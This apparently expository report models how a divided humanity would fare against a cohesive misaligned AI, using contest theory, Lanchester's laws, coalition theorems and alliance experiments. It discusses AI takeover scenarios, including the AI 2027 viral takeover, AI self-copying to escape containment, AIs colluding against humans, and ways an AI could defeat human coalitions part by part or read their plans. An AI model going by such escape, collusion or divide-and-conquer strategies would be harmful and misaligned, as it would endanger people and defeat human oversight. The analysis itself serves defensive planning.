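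Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, analyzes a contest between two identical groups, each with one member who values the prize at 60 and two who value it at 30. In equilibrium, the member with the higher stake in each group contributes 15 and the other two contribute nothing.

The same logic implies that, with linear costs, c against a single AI is the largest stake divided by the sum of all stakes. It is 10 percent for ten equal actors, as before, and 50 percent for a group with stakes of 60, 30 and 30. If the country with the most to lose had a quarter of the total stake, c would be 25 percent however many other countries there were. Inequality helps in this model because one country has enough at stake to act. But all the effort then comes from that country, so humanity's strength depends on its budget. If its money runs out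 before it reaches the effort it wants, the country with the next-largest stake has a reason to contribute too.

Quadratic costs change this result too. Members then contribute in proportion to their stakes, and c is n^(−1/2) however the stakes are distributed. Three actors, for example, would keep 58 percent of their strength.

Some members may even want their own side to lose. Baik and Lee give the example of two regions competing to host an airport, which some residents want for the jobs and others oppose because of the noise. Each resident can support the region's bid or sabotage it. As long as a region's support exceeds its sabotage, each unit of sabotage does more damage than the last, so an opponent does best either to do nothing or to cancel the region's entire effort. Suppose the strongest supporters in both regions have equal stakes and sabotage is as effective as support. Nobody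 sabotages if no opponent would lose more than half of what those supporters would gain. If the strongest opponents in each region would lose at least twice that gain, their sabotage outweighs the support, and the regions compete to avoid getting the airport.

That model's equilibria do not carry over directly, because both of its groups contain people who want to lose and a cohesive AI would contain none. But the incentive to do nothing or everything could arise on the human side alone. A government that expected a victorious coalition to destroy it might have reason to wreck the joint defence completely, even if it gave the AI no resources.

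### When the weakest or the best effort decides

The discussion so far has assumed that efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) introduced the other two aggregation rules, weakest-link and best-shot.

In a group of ten, the rules give very different results when some members give only a tenth of the full share each would give under perfect unity.

| Contributions | Efforts add | Weakest decides | Best decides |
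|---|---|---|---|
| Nine give full shares, one gives 10% | 91% | 10% | 100% |
| One gives a full share, nine give 10% | 19% | 10% | 100% |
| All ten give 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a 4-to-1 lead over the AI and m = 2, humans need 75 percent coordination for a 90 percent chance of winning. If one member in ten is reluctant, coordination stays above that level when members' efforts add up, but falls far below it when the weakest member's effort determines the result.

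The 100 percent figures assume that members can't pool their effort. If ten laboratories could merge into one project that did ten times as much as any one of them, ten separate projects would achieve only a tenth of what a united humanity could. Their duplicated work is a coordination loss even if every laboratory tries as hard as it can.

#### Incentives under each rule

Under the weakest-link rule, one reluctant member can hold down the whole group's result, but members also have less reason to be reluctant, because nobody else can make up for a member that cuts its effort. When efforts are added together, a member that does so loses only a little of the total. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with this additive case, groups underprovide less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. He thought disasters resemble the weakest-link case, since a community's survival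 may depend on each person doing their duty, and that this explains why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that if members are identical and the outcome depends on the lowest effort, self-interested members can reach the same effort as under full cooperation, whatever the group's size. Coordination efficiency could then be 100 percent, compared with 10 percent for ten members with linear costs whose efforts add. But any lower level of effort that everyone matches, including zero, is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by exceeding the others. The group can therefore fail simply because its members expect little effort from each other.

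Varian finds that when the lowest effort determines the outcome, members who act in turn reach the best of these equilibria, because each knows that later members will match its effort up to the level they want themselves. When efforts add up, acting in turn is never more reliable than acting at once, because an early mover can do nothing and leave the work to someone who cares less. A state could therefore gain by announcing early that it would not pay for a common defence.

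If members differ, the weakest-link rule limits the group's effort to what the member with the least to gain relative to cost will contribute. Sheremeta compares two groups whose stakes total 120, one split 90, 15 and 15 and the other 60, 30 and 30. If efforts add, the first group's leader contributes 21.6 and the second's 14.4, so the first group wins 60 percent of the time. If only the lowest effort counts, Sheremeta's formula for the best equilibrium gives efforts per member of about 3.3 in the first group and 6.7 in the second, so the first group wins only a third of the time. A coalition whose leader has much more at stake than the other members may therefore do well at raising money for a joint defence but badly at tasks that every member must carry out.

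Varian also models one defender against one attacker, where the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to its stake than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If it is higher, the defender must exert full effort while the attacker keeps attacking. Ten equal defenders acting as one have ten times the stake of any one of them, at the same cost per unit of effort. Uniting could therefore end the attack altogether, which a gradual measure like c does not capture.

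#### Which rule fits which task

Many defensive tasks are at least roughly additive. One contributor's money, ammunition, computing power or hours of network monitoring can replace another's.

Containment is closer to the weakest-link rule. If a misaligned AI could copy itself to any poorly guarded data centre and rebuild from there, it would need only one country to fail. Suppose each of the 193 UN member states must contain the threat on its own territory, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that all succeed is 0.99^193, or about 14 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each state would need to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time, failing about once in 1,800 attempts.

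Inventions follow the best-shot rule. One laboratory might find a way to detect hidden copies of the AI, and everyone could then use that method. If 193 states each had an independent 1 percent chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86 percent. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth, which one successful effort could deflect. It expresses confidence that the money would be found, because the incentive to act is so strong. Funding may be less certain for an AI threat, because governments could disagree about whether the threat exists until it is too late.

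Both results depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If all states used the same security software, they would tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise the chance that all contain the threat from 14 percent to as much as 99 percent in the extreme case. Uniform standards therefore help when every state must succeed. Varied approaches are better when one success is enough, because research programmes that were too similar would also tend to fail together, and the chance that any of them finds a solution would fall from 86 percent towards 1 percent.

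Real defences mix these rules, as Varian notes about systems in general. One laboratory may discover how to repair a software flaw, many governments may pay to distribute the repair, and every operator of a vulnerable machine must install it. If operators fail to install it, the laboratory's discovery can be wasted.

How a group can reduce the loss depends on the aggregation rule. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) models best-shot contests in which members choose whether to take part and the group with the best single effort always wins. It finds that total investment rises when members learn who else is taking part on their own side and how much each has to gain. Members otherwise hold back in the hope that someone else will act, but this information shows the member with the most to gain that the work falls to them. Telling the rival groups as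 well can raise or lower investment.

For additive tasks, Varian shows that a fine can restore the ideal effort. If the system fails, the member who could have prevented the failure most cheaply must pay for everyone else's losses. Under the weakest-link rule, such a fine is not enough, and members need a standard of care with penalties for falling below it. If failure means humanity has lost, no court will remain to collect a fine, so inspectors would have to enforce any standard in advance.

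### Allies who must divide the spoils

Survival would benefit everyone, but a human victory might also leave spoils, such as captured data centres or control over the institutions set up afterwards. Allies who must divide these spoils have less reason to fight for them. In standard models, allies end up no better off than if they had fought separately, which economists call the alliance formation puzzle.

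Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, start with three equal parties who fight separately over a prize worth 1, with linear costs and m = 1. Each exerts an effort of 2/9 and wins a third of the time, so any two of them have a combined chance of two-thirds. If two of them form an alliance and agree in advance to split the prize evenly, each ally gains only half the prize from a joint victory and can rely on the other's effort, so their combined effort drops from 4/9 to 1/9. The outsider's effort stays at 2/9. The allies' joint chance of winning falls to one-third, and the outsider's expected gain after costs rises from 1/9 to 4/9.

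The allies in this model split the prize peacefully. If they expected to fight each other for it instead, beating the outsider would be worth less to them. In a second contest under the same rules, each would win half the time and spend a quarter of the prize on fighting, leaving each with an expected gain of a quarter of the prize. Their joint chance of beating the outsider would be only 20 percent.

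The problem grows quickly with the number of allies. An equal split among n allies is worth 1/n of the prize to each, but a fight among all of them is worth only 1/n². Against an enemy that values the whole prize, ten allies who trusted each other to share would together exert a tenth as much effort as the enemy, or a hundredth if they expected a fight.

Boudreau and Sanders propose two changes that work together. The first is cost complementarity, where each ally's participation makes the other's effort easier. In Syria, for example, American aircraft made ground fighting easier, while troops on the ground found targets for the aircraft. The second is proportional sharing, where each ally's share of the prize matches its share of the joint effort. This restores the incentive each ally had when it fought alone.

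In their model, the strength of complementarity ranges from 0 to just under 1. Their formulas give allies who split the prize evenly a 41 percent chance of winning at a strength of 0.5, and no more than a 50 percent chance at any strength. Allies who share the prize proportionally have an 83 percent chance at a strength of 0.5 and a two-thirds chance with no complementarity. Proportional sharing removes the free-riding, and complementarity makes the alliance stronger than its separate members.

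Boudreau and Sanders cite NATO as evidence. In the early 1960s, when the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence that protected every member, larger economies spent a greater share of their income on defence than smaller ones. This pattern disappeared after 1967, when NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on each member's conventional forces, and members' burdens came to match their benefits more closely. By the 2000s, burdens no longer matched benefits, and the earlier pattern had returned. The timing fits the theory, but the evidence concerns peacetime budgets, and much else about the alliance changed over those decades.

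Proportional sharing is hard to apply to survival, because nobody can give a smaller share of it to a state that contributed nothing. It could apply to the spoils if states trusted the agreement to divide them. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that an outside superpower might enforce the split, or that allies might honour it to preserve an alliance they will need again. If all of humanity is fighting the AI, there is no outside superpower to enforce the split, and the allies may no longer need each other once the AI is defeated.

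## Models of a divided side beaten part by part

Free-riding weakens a group by reducing what each member contributes. But a group whose members all contribute fully can still lose if its enemy fights them one at a time. Models of this danger measure division by the number of separate parts, k, instead of by the effort that goes to waste. (This k has nothing to do with the constant in the difference form.)

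### Battles in succession

Peter Park and Max Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* treats a conflict as a gambler's ruin, a probability problem in which two players bet until one runs out of money. The two sides fight a series of battles along a line of positions. The winner of each battle advances one position and the loser falls back one, so a side can regain lost ground. A side with k parts loses the war once it has lost k more battles than it has won. Having more parts therefore lets a side survive a larger net loss of battles, but dividing the same total strength into more parts makes it weaker in each one.

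Both sides in the paper are human movements. One wants to limit AI to uses that assist people, and the other wants AI to replace human work without such limits. This report extends the model to a fight against an AI system, and the figures below do not come from the paper. The letters for each side's number of parts are swapped between the paper's text and its equation for the odds of a battle. The version below follows the equation, with new letters.

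Suppose humans have k parts and the AI side has j. If m is 1, the odds in the AI's favour in a single battle are

b = kE/(jR)

and the chance that humans win the war is

(1 − b^k) / (1 − b^(k + j))

or k/(k + j) when b is exactly 1.

A cohesive adversary has j = 1. Suppose it has a quarter of humanity's strength, with R = 4 and E = 1. An undivided humanity fights one battle and wins it 80 percent of the time. If humanity is in two parts, each part is only twice as strong as the AI, and the calculation has three steps:

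1. Humans win the first battle, and with it the war, with a chance of 2/3.
2. If they lose the first battle, they have a 2/3 chance of winning the next, which returns them to where they started. If they lose that one too, they lose the war.
3. Their overall chance, q, is therefore 2/3 + (1/3 × 2/3)q, which gives q = 6/7, or about 86 percent.

A little division helps because it lets humans survive a defeat. An undivided humanity fights only one battle, and the AI, though weaker, has a one-in-five chance of winning it by luck. A humanity split in two is more likely to lose any given battle, but it can survive losing one. As the number of parts grows, the weakness of each part eventually outweighs the benefit of surviving more defeats. Humans win 80 percent of the time when split into four parts, each exactly as strong as the AI, and 50 percent of the time when split into eight.

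When m is 1 and the opponent is united, the formula implies that humans do better divided than united if they have fewer than R/E parts, equally well if they have exactly R/E, and worse if they have more. In Christiano's 99-to-1 case with E = 1, humanity split into ten parts is almost certain to win. Split into 99 parts, it wins 99 percent of the time, the same as if it were united. But if the 193 UN member states had equal strength and fought one at a time, they would win only 51 percent of the time, or 5 percent if the AI were ten times as effective.

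These results depend on what a battle does to the loser. In the paper's model, a side can gain lives only by dividing its strength, but a software system might keep backup copies without weakening its main force. By contrast, an AI that relied on secrecy might not survive any defeat. The table shows the human chance of winning under each assumption, with R = 4 and E = 1. It also includes a version of the basic model with more decisive battles.

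| Human parts | Basic model | Basic model, m = 2 | AI has four lives at full strength | Any defeat destroys the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% | 76% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 8 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 96% |

An AI that cannot survive a defeat must beat every human part in a row, so more division always helps humans. If the AI can return at full strength after each of its first three defeats, eight human parts have almost no chance. How much division humans could withstand therefore depends heavily on how well the AI recovers from defeat.

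Humanity's chance of winning also depends on whether fighting on home ground is an advantage. Park and Tegmark include a parameter that shifts the odds once one side pushes the other back into its own territory. If humans' odds double on their own territory, a humanity divided into eight parts wins 80 percent of the time in the basic model, as often as an undivided one. If their odds halve there, it wins 40 percent of the time.

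The paper's main theorem, that complete unity is best against a strong enough opponent, holds for any decisiveness and any advantage or disadvantage on home ground. In the basic model, a united opponent is strong enough if it has more than half of humanity's strength. Park and Tegmark assume for the rest of the paper that the opponent is strong enough, which they consider realistic because the AI industry has so many resources and its systems keep improving. Christiano's AI would have to be about 50 times as effective per unit as humans for the theorem to apply.

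### Why the parts may stay separate

Parts of humanity may refuse to unite even when uniting would improve humanity's chances. In the second half of Park and Tegmark's model, every member must agree to a merger, and each bears a cost for it whether or not their side wins. A member vetoes the merger if that cost exceeds the value of victory multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning.

This increase is largest when the opponent is neither very weak nor overwhelmingly strong. If a united AI is twice as strong as humanity, merging two human parts into one raises the chance of winning from 24 to 33 percent. If the AI is 100 times as strong, the merger raises the chance from about 0.5 to 1 percent. If the AI has slightly more than half of humanity's strength, the chance rises from 63 to 65 percent. People who wrongly think the AI is unbeatable and people who wrongly think it is harmless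 therefore both see little to gain from merging. Park and Tegmark call them defeatist and complacent, respectively.

Three other obstacles can prevent a merger in the model. Myopic members care too little about the future to make sacrifices for unity now, and naive members underestimate how much they would lose in a defeat. Members who expect to benefit if their own side loses would veto a merger even if it required no sacrifice. The unanimity rule is strict, since real coalitions can often proceed without a reluctant member, but the model shows how a single veto could keep humanity divided.

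### Lanchester's laws

Park and Tegmark's AI fights every battle at full strength. Frederick Lanchester's combat equations, which are the limit of very high decisiveness, instead describe how a fight wears down both sides. In a 1916 book on military aircraft, Lanchester suggested what became known as the square law. *A Monte Carlo Model of Lanchester's Square Law* defines a force's effectiveness under this law as the average effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both inflicts more losses and gives the enemy more targets to divide its fire among.

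Thayer Watkins derives the law by asking when two forces would lose the same proportion of their strength in the same time. The equations also show how much an army loses by fighting in separate parts. Suppose the AI has A units, humans have H, and all units are equally effective.

1. At each moment, the AI loses units at a rate proportional to the number of humans it faces, and the humans lose units at a rate proportional to the number of AI units.
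2. The difference between the squares of the two numbers therefore stays constant during a fight. Destroying a human part of size H/k reduces the square of the AI's number by (H/k)².
3. Destroying k such parts in turn reduces it by k × (H/k)², or H²/k.
4. A single human force of size H/√k would cost the AI the same amount. Division into k parts therefore leaves humans with 1/√k of their united numerical strength.

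A side that outnumbers its opponent 3 to 1 only breaks even if it is split into nine equal parts that fight one at a time. If 300 human units meet 100 AI units as one force, the humans win and lose only about 17 units. If they fight in nine groups of about 33, the first group destroys about 6 AI units before the AI wipes it out. The AI then has about 94 units left to face the second group, and the ninth fight leaves both sides with nothing. If the humans are split into more than nine equal groups, the AI wins.

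Under the square law, humans with Christiano's 99-to-1 advantage would break even with the AI if they were divided into 9,801 parts. The law is less sensitive to effectiveness than to numbers, so an AI whose units each fought 100 times as well would only match an AI with ten times as many units. Humans would then break even at 98 parts. In an example from a University of Oxford lecture on air combat, one force has twice as many units as the other, but the other's units are each three times as effective. The larger force wins if it stays together, because the square of 2 is more than 3. If it splits in half, the smaller force can beat each half in turn.

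In these calculations the AI never replaces its losses. If it could return to full strength between fights, by building more machines or moving its software to new ones, humans would break even when each part was as strong as the AI. Splitting into three equal parts would then cancel a 3-to-1 advantage, and splitting into 99 would cancel a 99-to-1 advantage. How quickly the AI recovered could matter as much as its initial strength, so humans who couldn't attack together would do better to attack in quick succession.

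Lanchester also proposed a linear law for ancient warfare, in which soldiers fight one against one. Sheriff (2016), in *Weekend quote*, explains that if each soldier kills exactly one enemy and dies, the number of survivors equals the difference in size between the two armies. Under this law, dividing an army does not increase its losses, provided that the enemy cannot replace its own. Three hundred human units would destroy 100 AI units and have 200 left, whether they fought together or in nine groups.

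Whether division by itself does harm therefore depends on the choice of law. The square law's 1/√k equals the coordination efficiency that free-riding leaves when costs are quadratic, but the two losses have different causes and could occur together. If they were independent, ten actors who held back and also fought one at a time would keep about 10 percent of their strength, instead of the 32 percent they would keep with either problem alone.

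Park and Tegmark describe a Second World War battle in North Africa in which 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians, whose defensive positions were too far apart to support each other. Under the square law, with troops of equal quality, the Italians would lose only if they were split into more than 17 separate parts. The British were also much more mobile, so we cannot tell from the battle how much of the defeat was due to division.

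*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* provides more systematic evidence from several air campaigns. It finds that air combat does not follow the square law and that attack and defence work differently. It concludes that outnumbered air defenders should disperse their aircraft and use them sparingly, as the British did in the Battle of Britain. If conflict with an AI resembled air defence, the square law could greatly overstate the harm done by division.

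### Blocks the size of the AI

Jessica Taylor's theorems on coalitions, which Christiano used for his symmetry argument, concern games in which players divide a prize. Each player's share is zero or more, and the shares add up to one. The games are symmetric, meaning that if players trade actions, they also trade shares.

The theorem that supports Christiano's case implies that a coalition with 99 of 100 players can secure at least 99 percent of the prize on average if it knows the remaining player's strategy. It needs to know the probabilities with which that player chooses each action, but not which action the player will choose this time. The general proof is short:

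1. Divide the majority into blocks, each with as many players as the minority. Any players left over can do anything.
2. Let each block choose its members' actions at random, using the same probabilities as the minority.
3. Since the game is symmetric and every block plays like the minority, each block expects the same share as the minority.
4. With 99 such blocks and one minority of equal size, the minority can expect at most a hundredth of the prize.

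The blocks choose independently and do not need to share secrets. Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it hard for all of humanity to keep a common plan hidden. In this proof, only members of the same block need a common plan, so no block needs to be more cohesive than the AI.

Humanity needs larger cohesive blocks as the AI's share of the world's resources grows. Against an AI with 0.01 percent, a large company might be big enough to be a block. If the AI had 1 percent, many countries would have to combine to match it, and if it had 10 percent, only a few of the largest powers or alliances would be big enough.

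Taylor acknowledged that the theorem is very hard to apply to the world because the best way to gain resources depends on where one is. An AI inside a data centre cannot take the same action as a farming cooperative. Each action in the theorem therefore has to stand for a general method of turning one's circumstances into a plan, and she did not know how one group could copy another's method. The guarantee also concerns an average share, so it does not protect humans in a contest where a single loss is fatal.

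Cohesion within blocks protects a proportional share, but full cohesion can give even a bare majority nearly complete control. Taylor's other theorem uses a game in which every player picks a number and those who pick the most popular one share the prize. With 100 numbers to choose from, a majority that secretly agrees on one at random gets at least 99 percent of the prize, even if it contains only 51 of 100 players. A majority that cannot coordinate has no such guarantee.

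#### A majority that loses

Taylor's guarantee is weaker when the majority does not divide evenly into blocks. In one game, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1, and those who chose the other colour divide the payments equally. Two players form a coalition and choose one red and one blue. The other three cannot break even, although they are a majority and can see what the pair has chosen:

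- If all three choose the same colour, the pair gains 3 and the majority loses 3.
- If they split two and one, three players in total pay 1 each, and the two who chose the other colour get 1.5 each. The pair gains 0.5 and the majority loses 0.5.

When results are converted into shares of a fixed prize, the majority gets at most half the prize, although it has three-fifths of the players. Two of the three could form a block of their own to match the pair, but the third would have no partner, and everyone else's gain would come from its loss. If the three share their losses equally, each loses a sixth of a unit. If two abandon the third, they gain 0.5 between them and the third loses 1, even though all three choose the same colours as before. A cohesive minority can therefore give some members of the majority a reason to desert the rest.

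In larger versions of the game, a majority with just under two-thirds of the players may be unable to secure more than half the prize. The problem nearly disappears when the minority is small, because few players are then left without a block, and none are when a single player faces 99. The counterexample therefore matters little in Christiano's case, but would matter if an AI had gained a third of the world's resources.

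### Plans without communication

Members of a block still have to coordinate their choices, and an AI might be able to jam or read their messages. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, measure how much a coalition loses when its members cannot coordinate during play. They study symmetric zero-sum games in which one player faces a coalition of all the others. A synchronous coalition can make a joint random choice at the moment of play. Members of an asynchronous coalition agree in advance on each member's probability of taking each action, then choose independently. If the others do not form a coalition, the lone player breaks even on average.

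The coordination loss depends on the game. Buck and colleagues begin with two versions of odds and evens, in which three players each show one or two fingers.

In the version called odd man out, a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. A synchronous coalition of two can secretly agree to show the same number, chosen at random. The lone player then differs from them half the time, and so loses 1 on average. Without a secret joint choice, the pair gains nothing. If they always show one fixed number, the lone player copies it, and if they choose independently, they often fail to match each other.

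In odd man in, three players each show one or two fingers, and the two who match each pay 1 to the one who differs. Two players can form a coalition by agreeing permanently that one will show one finger and the other two. The third player then always matches one of them and pays 1 to the other. The plan works just as well if the third player knows it, so the coalition loses nothing by being unable to communicate during play.

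A version of odd man in with rock, paper and scissors gives an intermediate result. A synchronous coalition chooses a random pair of different options, and the lone player loses 2/3 on average. If the coalition's members can't communicate during play, their best strategy is for one always to choose rock while the other chooses randomly between paper and scissors. The lone player then loses 1/2 on average, three-quarters of the loss against a synchronous coalition. Buck and colleagues also prove that an asynchronous coalition gains nothing in a three-player mathematical version of the poker game Guts.

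The loss can be much greater in larger groups. Suppose an AI hides in one of ten data centres, and three countries must all strike the same one at once to destroy it. If they secretly share a random choice, they succeed one time in ten. If each chooses independently, the best they can guarantee is one success in 1,000, because all three must happen to choose the right site. A fourth country that also had to join the strike would reduce the chance to one in 10,000, while a shared secret would keep it at one in ten. So the loss from uncoordinated choices has no fixed upper limit, and each additional ally whose participation is essential makes it worse. (This example is illustrative and not from the paper.)

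A defence that still worked after the AI had read the plan would avoid this problem. Fixed divisions of labour, as in odd man in, are more robust than surprise attacks whose timing has to stay secret. The AI's copies might also have trouble communicating if humans cut the links between their data centres. But they could act together without messages if they could all work out the same apparently random choice from data they stored in advance.

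### The case for dispersed defence

Division can make humanity harder to destroy if survivors can regroup after a defeat. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for dispersal on these grounds in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, secretly infects almost everyone with engineered viruses and triggers them all at once. Drones then kill the survivors.

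Buterin doubts that such a clean victory is likely if defensive technology also improves. He roughly estimates that better air filtering could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quickly notifying infected people by a factor of 3, and even crude improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, they cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he expects a 10- to 20-fold reduction to stop even measles from spreading. He concedes that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose.

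He sets three conditions for these countermeasures to work. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences immediately. And it must not dominate the information people receive so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He worries that a single global security system would fail the first condition, because a powerful AI could take it over and turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

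Dispersal removes this single point of failure, but only if the local systems are independent. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of disabling any one security system. It would disable a single global system 80 percent of the time, but would disable all of ten independent systems only 11 percent of the time. Shared software would remove most of this advantage. Containment still fails if any one system fails, so dispersal is better suited to ensuring that some people survive than to containing the AI.

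Buterin's argument also depends on someone building the defences. He expects that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the leading companies would probably have merged with or crushed their rivals by then, leaving no aligned competitor to do this work. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thought aligning their systems would probably set them back by more than that. Tom Davidson thought a six-month gap might be acceptable because the AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He took Buterin's argument as a reason not to concentrate AI development in a single project.

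Having several independent AIs would not help if they all turned against humans. Lukas Finnveden, also in the discussion, warned that misaligned AIs built by different developers might collude to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why they would deal with each other instead of with people, since a single defector could expose all the others and legal institutions make human promises more credible. Finnveden supported offering such deals, but thought humans would probably not make a large offer even if it could prevent a takeover. Both assumed that the AI side is divided, which would give humans an opportunity that a fully cohesive adversary would not.

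Kokotajlo accepted that local defences might prevent a sudden, total victory for the AI, but he denied that they would stop it from winning the war that followed. France might protect its power grid and computer networks against superhuman hacking, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industries of the United States and China. Finnveden suggested that governments could use AIs from several companies in their armed forces, so that no single system controlled them all. Kokotajlo expected the United States to reject this because it would slow it down in its race with China.

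By the time Kokotajlo's war begins, the AI controls the world's two largest economies, so it is no longer a small minority. Suppose the forces opposing it are dispersed among ten countries, each with a tenth of the AI's force and units of equal quality. Together they would match the AI. If it attacked them one at a time and could not replace its losses, it would lose only about 5 percent of its force under Lanchester's square law, but all of it under his linear law. If its factories kept running between attacks, it could defeat all ten under either law.

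## Laboratory contests between alliances and single players

The free-riding formula assumes that people care only about their own gains. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to compete in small contests, some of which set an alliance against a single opponent. In the usual design, called a lottery contest, players spend points on effort and lose them whether or not they win. A side's chance of winning the prize equals its share of all the points spent, so m is 1. Costs are linear, which in theory produces the most free-riding.

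### Two allies against one opponent

In *Brothers in arms* (2013), Ke, Konrad and Morath put two allies against a single player. Their 2010 working paper gives detailed results for 240 students in Munich across four versions of the experiment. In the basic version, three players competed for 450 points, worth 10 euros, and each could spend up to 250 points. The allies' spending was added together, and if they won, they split the prize evenly. They couldn't communicate, and the experimenters randomly matched players with new partners and opponents in each of the 12 rounds.

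In theory, self-interested allies should spend 50 points between them and the single player 100, which would give the alliance a one-in-three chance of winning. In the last six rounds, the allies spent about 148 points and the single player about 137, so the alliance's chance was about 52 percent. In a questionnaire afterwards, only about a third of the allies who had split prizes evenly said they had tried to benefit from their partner's effort by spending less than their partner did.

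Comparing the ratio of efforts with the ratio under full cooperation gives an implied value for coordination efficiency, c. (These conversions are not in the papers.)

1. Two allies who acted as one would value victory at the full 450 points, just as the single player does. Each side would then spend 112.5 points, a ratio of 1.
2. Self-interested allies would spend 50 points against 100, a ratio of 0.5. The predicted c is 50 percent, the same as the free-riding formula gives for two actors with linear costs.
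3. The observed ratio was 148 to 137, or 1.08, so the implied c is about 108 percent.

A c above 100 percent means the allies made more effort, relative to their opponent, than a pair maximizing its joint earnings would have.

### Why the ratio matters

The allies spent almost three times the predicted amount, but this overstates how united they were, because people who compete alone also overspend. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments on contests between individuals. Players spent significantly more than predicted in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72 percent.

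Overspending by the same percentage on both sides does not change the ratio. If the allies and the single player had each spent 72 percent more than predicted, c would still have been 50 percent. It reached 108 percent because the allies overspent by 195 percent and the single player by only 37 percent.

One cause of overspending is the pleasure of winning. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40 percent of players spent points on a prize worth nothing. This pleasure can reduce free-riding, because each ally enjoys the whole victory even if they split the prize. But for the pleasure alone to raise the ratio of efforts from 0.5 to 0.9, it would have to be worth 1,800 points to each player, four times the prize. Players with that much at stake would have spent far more than they did.

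Mistakes are a more awkward explanation, because they can look like cooperation. A single player who picked a number between 0 and 250 at random would spend 125 points on average, and two allies who did so would spend 250 between them. If about half of all choices were random and the rest followed the theory, the allies would spend about 148 points, which matches what they did spend, and the single player about 112. Sheremeta found some support for this explanation in a contest where theory predicted an effort of 22.5 points. Players who received 60 points to spend used 29.3 on average, while those who received 40 used 21.0.

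Ke and colleagues also ran a version with a prize of 900 points, and efforts roughly doubled. But the researchers had also doubled the spending limit, so efforts chosen at random would have doubled too. Some of the apparent unity in these experiments may therefore reflect players' confusion.

### When allies expect to fight over the spoils

In another version, allies who won had to compete against each other for the whole prize in a second contest under the same rules. Theory predicts this would cut their joint effort against the outsider from 50 points to 18 and the outsider's effort from 100 to 72, giving a c of 25 percent.

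The working paper and the published article differ on whether people behaved this way. According to the abstract of the working paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), the expected fight did not discourage the allies from making a large effort. In the published article, Ke and colleagues concluded that allies expected a vigorous internal fight and put in less joint effort because of it. They repeated this conclusion in a footnote to a related paper, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013).

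Even the working paper's figures are consistent with an effect. In the last six rounds, allies who expected to fight each other spent about 134 points together and their opponents about 165, which implies a c of 81 percent instead of 108. Higher spending by single players accounted for more of this change than lower spending by allies. But doubling the prize should not affect c, and the version with a doubled prize of 900 points, which the allies split evenly, gave a c of 90 percent. Each version had only 12 independent groups of players, so chance could explain much of the difference between 81 and 108 percent.

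Accounts of the experiment also differ on how much allies free-rode when they did not have to fight each other later. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), reports that allies who shared peacefully made only half the single player's effort between them. This would put c at 50 percent, as theory predicts. In the working paper, however, each ally spent about half as much as the single player, so the press release may have confused one ally's effort with the joint effort. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, cites the published article among many that replicate earlier findings of heavy overspending and very little free-riding. The working paper's higher estimate is probably closer to the truth, but a c of around 50 percent remains possible.

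The different versions all report that solidarity did not outlast the common enemy. In the last six rounds reported in the working paper, former allies typically spent 76 percent of the prize, or about 340 of the 450 points they had just won, on fighting each other. Theory predicted 50 percent. Strangers in an otherwise identical contest spent 80 percent, which was not significantly different, though there were only 24 of them. The published article, however, concludes that former allies fought harder than strangers. Such infighting does not lower c, which measures effort against the outsider, but a human coalition that defeated an AI could waste much of what it won in the same way.

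Allies in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* could share peacefully or fight each other. An even split gave each ally 225 points, while a fight was worth only 112.5 after costs if both fought as theory predicts. Yet when the peaceful split favoured one ally, the other often chose to fight, even at a cost to themselves. Allies who expected a fight made less effort against the outsider. In one version, allies had to state publicly beforehand whether they intended to share peacefully. Most said they did, but fights were no less common. Fights were more likely, and fiercer, when one ally had contributed much more than the other. Ke and colleagues (2015) kept these conclusions in the published version.

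A coalition of states against an AI would almost certainly have unequal members, and nobody could force them to keep their promises about the spoils. Both conditions made allies less united in laboratory contests.

### Sharing by contribution

*Fight Alone or Together?* (Ke, 2013) tested proportional sharing, the proposed remedy for free-riding, with 216 participants and the same 450-point prize. Some participants competed in contests between three individuals, and others in contests between an alliance of two and a single player. Depending on the version, allies who won either split the prize in proportion to their efforts or entered a draw for all of it, with each ally's chance proportional to their effort. Theory predicts that every player in every version will spend 100 points.

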